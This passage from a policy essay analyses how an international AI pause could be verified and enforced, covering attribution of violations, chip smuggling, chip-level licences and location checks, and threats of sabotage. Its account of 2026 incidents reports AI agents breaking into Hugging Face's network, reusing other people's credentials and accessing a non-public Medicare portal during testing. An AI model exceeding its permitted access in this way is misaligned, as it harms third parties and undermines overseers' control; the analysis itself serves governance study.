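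The burden would fall on everyone who uses AI, since the same chips run permitted models. Barnett suggests less burdensome steps that governments could take before any agreement exists, such as restricting exports of chipmaking equipment and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Rented chips stay in large data centres, where inspectors can find them. Even with these steps, better algorithms could still make existing chips more dangerous.

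### Restricting research and publication

Barnett concludes that governments would probably need to limit some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues want such limits to be as narrow as possible, so that developers could still build useful specialised systems.

A chip register would miss much of this research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, and the MIRI draft leaves twice that amount unregistered.

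A hidden group might still discover a better algorithm with eight chips, but testing whether it works in a large model takes far more compute. The MIRI draft's list of approved training methods would prevent the group from using registered clusters to test or apply the algorithm. This protection lasts only as long as a dangerous training run is too large for hidden chips.

A ban would also discourage people from doing the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the guess speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the 100-fold fall in the earlier example would take 42 years instead of 4.2, or 11 years instead of 1.1. The slowdown would probably be smaller than that, because the researchers who carried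 on might be the most productive ones and AI systems could replace many of those who left. Once AI can do the research by itself, a hidden project will need compute but no human researchers.

Limits on publication matter most for unknown actors, because a published discovery helps everybody, including people whom no inspector could find, rather than just one group. The parties could require high-risk organisations to submit their results for review before publishing. American law has precedents. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of sensitive patent applications.

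Computer scientists, however, often work in public, and an important algorithm may be a short idea that is easy to pass on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that governments could also use the same powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that some developments can't easily be undone. Barnett classes algorithmic progress and the release of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of hardware as merely difficult to reverse.

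### Setting the limit by breakout time

Negotiators could also define the limit by how long a breakout would take. The 2015 nuclear deal restricted Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that the country would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. An AI agreement could aim to ensure that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the best allowed models would need at least two or three years to build a dangerous system.

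This would usually mean setting the limit well below the danger point, because AI systems already help researchers build their successors and the last steps toward that point may go faster than the earlier ones.

The parties could lengthen the breakout time mainly by allowing only less capable models or by letting each holder keep fewer chips. If someone leaked a better algorithm or released a powerful model, the parties could tighten either limit to restore the margin. This approach would also address Gan's problem, since growth in compute would count against the margin even if nobody trained anything.

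It is hard to estimate how long a margin will last. Physicists can calculate how fast a given number of centrifuges will enrich a given stock of uranium, but AI researchers disagree even about how fast compute requirements have fallen in the past. A margin that lasts three years if those requirements fall threefold a year lasts 22 months if they fall sixfold, and under ten months if they fall 60-fold. Parties that need only one year therefore have reason to aim for two or three.

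Published models also limit how long the breakout time can be. The parties could order companies to delete their best closed models, but everyone could still start from the best open one. If that model could be developed into a dangerous one in less than two years, the parties can lengthen the breakout time only by restricting chips and research. Each month of open releases before an agreement therefore leaves negotiators less room to set a safe limit.

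## Tracing a violation to the one responsible

Noticing that someone has broken an agreement can be much easier than finding out who did it. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was still emitting CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, but tracing much of the emissions to eastern China took about another year. Parties to an AI agreement could face the same problem if someone anonymously released a model online that was more capable than the agreement allowed.

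The earlier calculation of how reliably parties must trace violations treated each potential violator separately. When there are several suspects, each one's behaviour also affects how guilty the others look.

### How suspects hide behind one another

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky modelled this problem with cyberattacks in mind in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). Their model has one defender and several potential attackers. In each round, at most one attacker gets a chance to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees some evidence of whether an attack happened and who was behind it, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. Under an AI pause, the attack would be a secret training run and the defender would be whoever enforces the pause.

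The defender can make three kinds of mistake. In a detection failure, it misses a real attack. When the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges, Iran at first blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers. In a false alarm, it sees an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian hacking attempt, but Michigan Democrats had hired the hackers to run a test. In a misidentification, it blames the wrong party. In 1998 American investigators attributed to Iraq intrusions into military computers that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi.

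The defender gains y from punishing a suspect, minus 1 if the suspect is innocent. It therefore punishes only if the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is a quarter, it must be more than 75% sure.

If one suspect starts to attack more often, the defender has more reason to blame that suspect for any attack it notices, and less reason to blame the others. The others then face less risk of punishment, so they attack more often too. Some attackers exploit this. According to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was convenient to imitate because it already had a reputation for hacking.

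### Two suspects and a better sensor

One of the numerical examples that Baliga and colleagues give carries over directly to a pause with two suspects, countries A and B. In each period there is a one-third chance that A has an opportunity to cheat, a one-third chance that B has, and a one-third chance that neither has. Punishment costs a cheat 1. Cheating is worth 1 to A on 80% of its opportunities and 0.5 on the rest. For B it is worth 1 half the time and 0.25 the other half. The other parties punish a country only if they are more than 75% sure of its guilt. They never see false alarms, and their evidence works like this:

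| Who cheated | Nobody notices | Evidence suggests A | Evidence suggests B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2/3 | Never |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If A cheats, it expects punishment two-thirds of the time, so it cheats only when the gain is 1. B expects punishment a third of the time and also cheats only when the gain is 1. A therefore takes 80% of its opportunities and B takes 50%. When the evidence suggests A, the probability that A is guilty is

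(0.8 × 2/3) / (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 76%

which is just enough for the others to punish it. Evidence that suggests B is conclusive, because A's cheating never produces it.

Now the inspectors install a sensor that catches every violation by A. The violations they used to miss, however, look like B's work:

| Who cheated | Nobody notices | Evidence suggests A | Evidence suggests B |
|---|---|---|---|
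| A | Never | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When the evidence suggests B, the probability that B is guilty is now only 38%, so the others stop punishing B. B then cheats at every opportunity. Because B is now a more likely culprit, the probability that A is guilty when the evidence suggests A falls from 76% to 62%, and the others stop punishing A as well. Once A also cheats at every opportunity, that probability rises to 67%, which is still too low for the others to resume punishing A. The inspectors miss fewer violations than before, but the chance of a violation in each period has risen from 43% to 67%.

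If the sensor had correctly identified A in those cases, the others would have punished A every time, and A could at best have broken even.

Anonymous developers can have the same effect as the bad sensor. If unidentified volunteers also produce evidence suggesting A in 2% of periods in the first table's example, then by the same arithmetic the others can never be more than 75% sure that A is guilty, however often A cheats. A few violations by people outside the agreement would give a signatory government a permanent excuse. This is a better reason to worry about small unknown developers than the models they could train, at least while those models remain far behind the leading ones.

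### Which improvements help

Better detection usually helps. Baliga and colleagues prove that a higher chance of noticing a violation always helps if the evidence about who did it stays as good as before. Fewer false alarms also always help. But noticing a violation can be worse than overlooking it when the evidence is too weak to justify punishing the culprit, because such cases make the evidence against everyone else less clear.

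More precise evidence can also weaken deterrence. In another of their examples, the United States sees signs of a North Korean attack after three-quarters of real attacks and in a quarter of quiet periods. It then learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it after one attack in four. When the code is absent, American officials have more reason than before to suspect a false alarm, so they punish less readily, and North Korea's attack rate rises from 25% to 33%. A hidden marker in a laboratory's models could cause the same problem if inspectors treated its absence as a sign of innocence.

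These results assume that suspects know how good the defender's evidence is and that the defender has a complete list of suspects. The second assumption is the doubtful one for AI.

### Two incidents in 2026

Two break-ins by AI agents in 2026 give some evidence of how attribution works in practice. Neither violated an agreement, and the developer in both cases was a well-known company that eventually came forward.

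On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reconstructed the attack within hours from a log of more than 17,000 events. But it added, "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents". The attacker could have been using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model.

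OpenAI had the missing information. In a technical report published in August, it said it had discovered suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day it concluded that this activity was probably related to the Hugging Face break-in. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible and that the break-in had happened during an internal test.

Even OpenAI did not recognise its own agents' work at first. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. Four days later, it asked for help cancelling some exposed login details. It recognised its agents' role only after learning that Hugging Face had already cancelled those details because the intruder had used them.

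The other case involved a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of the portal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, puts it at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in America.

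OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It told the Australian agency on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw the message the following afternoon. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The government had not noticed the breach on its own, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

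Hugging Face had noticed an intruder but could not identify it, and Australia had noticed nothing. Both learned from the developer who was responsible, Hugging Face within a week of the attack and Australia after 12 weeks.

### If the developer had stayed silent

Without OpenAI's email, Australia might never have learned of the breach. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion it suffered to the police, who could have asked for records from the online services the agents had used. But OpenAI later found that its agents had used other people's accounts at four of those services, one of them to relay traffic, so the records might have led first to innocent account holders.

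Outsiders can sometimes identify the developer responsible even if it hasn't come forward. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers linked OpenAI to AI agents that made more than 15,000 edits to a public wiki. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the edits stopped abruptly after visitors connected with the company looked at the site. OpenAI discussed the matter publicly only after a Reuters story, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The researchers were right, but anyone can put a company's name in a username, and a developer trying to hide would leave it out.

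Admissions also depend on what the developer chooses to reveal. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the July break-in but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to another article in Fortune (2026). The United States and China could pass on such admissions through the incident channel they have agreed to set up, but each government can report only what it has found out or a developer has told it.

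A forbidden training run would probably be harder to trace than either break-in. Both break-ins had victims with logs to search, while a secret run on a developer's own chips involves nobody else's computers.

### What could link a model to its maker

Investigators might start with a machine, a payment, a witness or only a finished model. The table gives a rough assessment of what each could establish.

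| Trace | What it can show | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | The last recorded owner of chips that inspectors have found | High for registered chips; low after smuggling or private resale |
| Cloud records | Which account rented computing power, when and how much | High if the provider keeps records and checks identities |
| Payments | Who paid for chips, electricity or staff | High through banks; slower and less certain with cryptocurrency |
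| Insiders | Who ordered the run and why | High with supporting documents; uncertain without them |
| Similarity between models | Which earlier model a new one probably came from | Fairly good for ancestry; poor for who did the work |

Chip and cloud records are the strongest evidence against a company that owns or rents hardware under its own name. They are much less useful if investigators have only a downloaded copy of a model's weights, because the weights don't show which chips were used to train them. A chip's owner may also have rented it to someone else, and a cloud customer may be a shell company.

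Cryptocurrency payments leave a permanent public record, but linking them to a person can take years. Thieves stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, and American investigators did not arrest the couple behind the laundering until 2022. A delay that long may still leave time to punish a thief, but an AI breakout could be over long before investigators identified who was responsible.

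An insider can reveal what equipment records don't show, such as whether a government ordered a run or merely failed to prevent it. However, a rival could plant a false witness. In a volunteer network, participants may know one another only by pseudonyms, so an insider might be unable to identify the others.

Comparing models works best for finding a model's ancestors. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called miqu, and others noticed that it resembled models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it. Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2. Investigators comparing models could therefore have traced miqu to Mistral and Meta, but neither company had uploaded it.

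A resemblance is also weaker evidence when there are more suspects. Suppose a test matches a model to its true maker 99% of the time and to any given innocent developer 1% of the time. With two equally likely suspects, a developer who matches is 99% likely to be the maker. With 200, about two innocent developers would also match, and that likelihood falls to 33%.

Investigators could narrow the list of suspects by estimating how much compute the model needed. Only about a dozen companies could have trained a model at the highest proposed limit, and a company could clear itself with logs that accounted for all its chips. For a model just above the strictest limit, 10^24 FLOP, the suspects would include anyone able to spend about a million dollars on rented chips. Investigators could easily leave the culprit off a list that broad, and then they couldn't find the culprit by elimination.

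If a network hides where its machines are, investigators have to rely on the attacker's behaviour. *Fifty Shades of Darknet* (2026) recommends studying an attacker's targets, tools and working rhythm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) expects AI to help investigators digest large amounts of evidence, but warns that attribution could get harder if many attackers use similar AI tools or imitate one another's style.

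### How sure a court or a government must be

A criminal court normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. International courts can also set a high standard. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice allowed circumstantial evidence to prove that Albania knew about the mines, but only if it left no room for reasonable doubt. Britain also suggested that Yugoslavia had laid them, but the court found the evidence too weak for such a serious charge.

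Governments have no fixed standard of proof for blaming another state. They can act on secret intelligence that they would never show a court, although a state that retaliates against the wrong country may itself break international law. After hackers attacked Sony Pictures in November 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea within a month, and the United States imposed new sanctions two weeks later. American prosecutors did not announce charges against a named North Korean programmer until September 2018. Parties with only months to stop an AI breakout could not wait for the evidence needed to bring criminal charges.

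How sure a government should be that it has identified the violator depends on how it plans to respond. If a response is worth 1 when the target is guilty and 1 − z when it is innocent, the government should act when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − 1/z. If z is 1.25 for demanding an inspection, the government needs to be only a little more than 20% sure. It should be more than 75% sure before imposing sanctions if z is 4, and more than 95% sure before bombing a data centre if z is 20.

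Baliga and colleagues warn that mild options can weaken deterrence, because an unsure government will be tempted to use them instead of the harsher punishment it would otherwise have imposed. Inspections are partly an exception because, although they do little direct harm to a cheat, they can produce the evidence that justifies a harsher punishment.

A government can deter more violations by committing in advance to punish on weaker evidence than it would want to act on when the time came. In the model, this makes every suspect less likely to cheat, although the best policy may be more lenient after especially ambiguous evidence. The proposal to treat a refused inspection as presumptive evidence of a violation would be one such commitment. Announcements may also have some deterrent effect without a binding commitment. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect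 Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, found that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate, even if its signals are noisy.

Coalitions have the further problem of agreeing. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) gives an attacker's expected payoff as

(1 − R)B − RC

where R is the probability that the coalition retaliates, B is the benefit of an attack that goes unpunished, and C is the cost of retaliation to the attacker. Attacking does not pay if R is at least B/(B + C), which is 50% when B and C are equal. Suppose each of two governments has a 60% chance of finding the evidence convincing, independently of the other. If both must agree, R is 36%, too low to deter. If either can act alone, R is 84%, but the coalition will also punish innocent countries more often.

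Under the MIRI draft, if the United States or China were suspected of a violation, it could veto a challenge inspection. The other country would then have to decide whether to act alone, based on its own intelligence.

If nobody can identify the developer, the parties have no one to punish, even under a lower standard of proof. They may still be able to stop the training run if they find the chips.

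## Restraining developers who have promised nothing

Governments can also act before a training run begins, even against a developer who has agreed to nothing and whose name they don't know. They can keep that developer from getting chips, build limits into the chips, or threaten to wreck the project. Each method still depends on identifying somebody or something other than the developer.

| Method | What governments have to identify | What escapes |
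|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Chipmakers, exporters and resellers | Chips bought through front companies or already abroad |
| Customer checks | The people behind a cloud account | Customers who split their work among providers; people who own their chips |
| Do-not-assist rules | Researchers and companies under members' laws | People whom no member can prosecute |
| Licences in chips | The chip and whoever is entitled to use it | Chips made without the feature |
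| Location checks | The chip and where it is allowed to be | Chips whose owners don't run the software |
| Threats of sabotage | The project's site and usually the state behind it | Projects that nobody has noticed |

### A coalition that not everyone joins

The MIRI draft would deny outsiders both chips and remote access to members' clusters. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt could then hold even if some countries never joined. Countries that already own many chips would have to be members, since export controls can't take those chips away.

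MIRI's proposed agreement would encourage countries to join by giving members access to supervised computing clusters and helping poorer ones with the costs. Members would ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that firms there could not undercut members by skimping on safety. A departing member would have to help neutralise its large clusters over 12 months, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it raced to build superintelligence.

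Under do-not-assist rules, members would make it illegal for their people and companies to fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a country outside the coalition would still risk arrest. MIRI also suggests paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

MIRI accepts that one reckless project outside the coalition could cancel out everyone else's restraint, so its historical examples are less reassuring than it suggests. It cites the sanctions against North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The world has so far survived that failure, but MIRI thinks it could not survive a comparable one with superintelligence.

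### The evidence from chip smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China never agreed to these controls, so they are the best available test of whether withholding chips from a country limits its AI development without its consent.

Isabel Juniewicz estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. She combined two methods. One starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say were smuggled and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of resellers in China by the amount each sells, which gives a median of 700,000.

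Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected. Juniewicz's central guess was 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. Other evidence suggests that the trade is large. Researchers at CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

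The biggest alleged cases involve identifiable companies. American prosecutors have accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI also cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. C4ADS (2026), which studies illicit networks, found that Megaspeed had a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

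An exporter can therefore know which company it is selling to and still not know who will use the chips. Catching one middleman can help, because that firm's records may reveal years of earlier sales.

Smuggling matters more when the compute threshold is low. At the speeds assumed earlier, 660,000 H100-equivalents could carry out about 5,000 separate runs of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, but only five of 10^27. If a coalition blocked 99.9% of a flow that large, the remaining 660 would be five times what a developer would need to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, but only about 1/200 of what a run of 10^27 FLOP would need in the same time.

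Small purchases matter too under the MIRI draft, which requires registration of anything above 16 H100s, though they hardly affect the balance between two great powers. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The suppliers were companies without credentials, and the chips were part of much larger contracts.

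The comparison is unfair to MIRI in one respect, because reselling restricted chips is legal in China and its government has no reason to help enforce American rules. If China joined a coalition, it would have its own reasons to stop the trade, and the remaining buyers would mostly be poorer and have fewer suppliers. Under those conditions, denying chips to outsiders could plausibly keep them from the largest training runs. Given the record of smuggling, there is much less reason to think it could stop the smaller runs that the strictest proposals ban.

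### Chips made at home

Export controls also give an excluded country a reason to make its own chips. Chinese firms are trying to reproduce each stage of the supply chain. Some experts think they are generations behind in critical equipment, while others think their best chip designs are approaching recent Western ones.

According to one forecast, Huawei's domestically made chips would supply about a quarter of the AI computing power China acquired in 2026. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory would be the main constraint on Huawei's output, which would grow substantially in 2027 and 2028. Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 chips would supply about 60% of the 2026 total. But Nvidia said in August that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Domestic and smuggled chips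 have therefore probably supplied a larger share than forecast.

This is consistent with MIRI's claim that outsiders could not make state-of-the-art chips if China, the United States and America's close allies were all members, but it shows how much the claim depends on China. If China stayed out, the coalition would face an opponent with its own chip industry. If China joined and left ten years later, its factories might no longer need anything the others could withhold.

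### Renting instead of buying

Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out the computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad, because American rules generally allowed such rentals. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced restrictions that target them by limiting shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give the department explicit authority over such rentals.

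Customer checks would work much as they do in banking. A cloud provider would establish who each customer is, who owns it, and why it wants the computing power. It could also count the chip-hours each customer used and raise a warning as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a scheme like this to enforce its existing rules and to learn how people get around them.

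A low threshold would make these checks burdensome. Supervision under the MIRI draft begins at 10^22 FLOP. At the speeds used earlier, a run of that size takes about 2,800 H100-hours, an amount many ordinary businesses and university groups use. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million H100-hours, which few customers could use unnoticed.

Customers can also divide a training run among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of BLOOM, an open model trained with 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which a developer could in theory have presented as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP. To catch this, providers would have to pool records about customers they compete for. Software can also help recognise AI training from power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in cooperative tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their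 work.

### Limits built into the chips

Controls in the chips themselves could keep working after a sale. The simpler kind checks where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Smugglers can slow the reply down but can't speed it up, so a chip in a distant country can't pass as a nearby one unless someone extracts its key. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

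A chip with a renewable licence deducts from an allowance as it computes, and its owner has to get a new licence from an authority before the allowance runs out. Otherwise, the chip stops or, in one design, drops to 1% of its normal performance. Designers could make tampering harder by spreading thousands of small locks across the chip, each controlling a circuit the chip needs. At 40,000 transistors per lock, 10,000 locks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

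Such a licence could stop a developer whom nobody can find, because a smuggled chip would stop working once its licence expired, wherever it was. The authority would still have to decide which licences to renew. If it renewed every licence unless someone reported the chip missing, a chip whose theft went unreported would keep working. If it required proof of ownership for each renewal, it would need the same register that the smuggler is trying to avoid.

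Ansari sorted 20 controls by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means engineers could build the control without fundamental research, and "needs research" means the control is plausible but lacks a working prototype.

| Control | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Usable now | Resale through other countries |
| Refusing service to cloud customers | Usable now | Customers can go to another country or buy chips |
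| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Coordination among providers |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Possible spoofing |
| Licences and off-switches in chips | Needs research | Years of chip design; physical attacks |
| Remote disabling from abroad | Needs research; politically speculative | Loss of national control |
| Large runs that several governments must approve electronically | Speculative | No design for managing the keys |

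The controls a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chip firms might take 18 months to four years to build them, and the new chips would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If development had started in April 2026, when Ansari's study appeared, the chips would have become widespread enough between late 2031 and 2034.

Someone with physical possession of a chip can also attack its locks. Ansari thinks good design could make this too expensive for companies and most non-state groups. A state's laboratory could defeat individual chips but would struggle to alter thousands, so a more serious danger is a backdoor that a state plants at the factory. To counter states, Ansari recommends designs that leave evidence of tampering. This helps only if inspectors can examine the chips, which they cannot do in a hidden cluster.

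None of these locks can control chips that manufacturers have already sold without them. Some existing chips, including the H100, have security features that could support a location check, but Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could decline the update. They also argue that old chips will still matter once they are a small share of the total, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips. A few hundred unregistered chips could break a low limit, however many monitored chips exist.

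American politicians have begun by trying to track where chips are. In November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Companies could comply through inspections, formal declarations or signals from the chips. The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

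The bill would let the government locate chips but would not disable those that smugglers had diverted. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

Later in November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its own tracking tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors, roughly 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch's census.

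### Threatening to disable a project

States could also try to deter a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would act earlier, before the project could give the rival dominance.

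The sabotage could escalate from covert interference, such as corrupting a training run, to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. A government that expected this would have less reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the threat to deter states. They would restrain terrorists and other rogue actors mainly by keeping chips away from them.

Because the prize is so large, the threat has to be very reliable. Suppose a project costs C and is worth V if nobody stops it, and rivals stop it with probability s. The project isn't worth starting if

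s ≥ 1 − C/V

If the prize is worth 20 times the cost of a project, rivals have to stop such projects at least 95% of the time to deter a developer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what successful deterrence requires, including red lines that states can monitor and both the ability and the will to carry out a threat. If states had a 90% chance of detecting a violation, a 90% chance of being able to sabotage the project and a 90% chance of being willing to, all independent, they would stop only 73% of projects. Further penalties, such as sanctions, would lower the 95% threshold.

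Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms, which are harder to detect, may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less hardware than they expected. Arnold also thinks a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report, and that at least a dozen American laboratories, some with many sites, are too many to watch closely. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly questions whether rivals would recognise the critical threshold before someone crossed it.

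Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They add that frontier projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that most laboratories have weak security. In their view, open discussion of red lines and verification would make states less likely to attack out of ignorance.

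This is a good answer for the largest projects, but it doesn't cover a group with a few hundred chips or a volunteer network in twenty countries. The original MAIM paper suggested that AI-assisted verification could help if development became less centralised. Arnold objects that such tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, meaning that sabotage can deter a project even if nobody finds out who carried it out. Somebody still has to find the target. Governments might not need the owner's name, since they could threaten to disable any unlicensed cluster above a certain size. But a state that attacked a site without knowing who owned it would not know who might retaliate.

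According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the threat works only if a project's security is strong enough to keep its technology from non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to see its progress and sabotage it. A developer that improved its defences against thieves would therefore also make the threat less credible. If it left them weak, someone could steal the model, and the threat would be useless against the thief.

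Critics also doubt that governments could define what would trigger an attack. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Refining MAIM* calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one red line: AI systems designing their successors without human researchers. They think superintelligence would follow months or years later, while David Abecassis of MIRI thinks it could take days or weeks. If he is right, a state might have no time to respond even if it saw the line crossed.

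### Surveillance, concentrated power and wrongful attacks

Customer checks and monitoring would affect many people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Ansari warns that these measures could expose private information, trade secrets and strategic plans. Established AI companies might also use the rules to keep universities and open-source developers from getting computing power, and an oppressive government could misuse a chip register.

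A remote off-switch would concentrate power even more, because the few countries that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, could shut down data centres in other countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of its member states, but it cannot turn off a reactor remotely. Designers could require several governments to agree before a chip is disabled, but any one of them could then refuse in order to protect its own developers or an ally's.

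Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse powers to monitor training and track researchers, and suggest shared control, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. Their main defence is that a race would be worse for freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument is convincing only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon, because anyone else would be accepting drawbacks that are certain to avoid a danger they consider remote.

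Threats of sabotage could lead a state to attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, American officials see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing for superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. They sabotage the project and China retaliates. Missing a real superintelligence project could be catastrophic too, so each side would feel pressure to act on weak evidence.

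An attack on a country that had never joined an agreement would also be hard to justify legally, because the country would have broken no promise. The UN Charter allows the use of force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and that sabotage would be self-defence. Few governments regard the training of an AI model as an act of war, though Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change.

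The danger may grow if projects become better protected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence promising but warns that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, states could threaten only missile strikes. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. That approach again needs governments that can make and keep promises to each other.

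## Five earlier restraints, with known and unknown violators

Governments and scientists have tried to restrain several other technologies, and five cases bear closely on AI: ozone-destroying chemicals, biological weapons, nuclear technology, the editing of human embryos, and Bitcoin mining. The violators were known in some cases and unknown in others. The five are not a random sample, and the record leaves out any violation that nobody discovered.

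### Why the Montreal Protocol enforces itself

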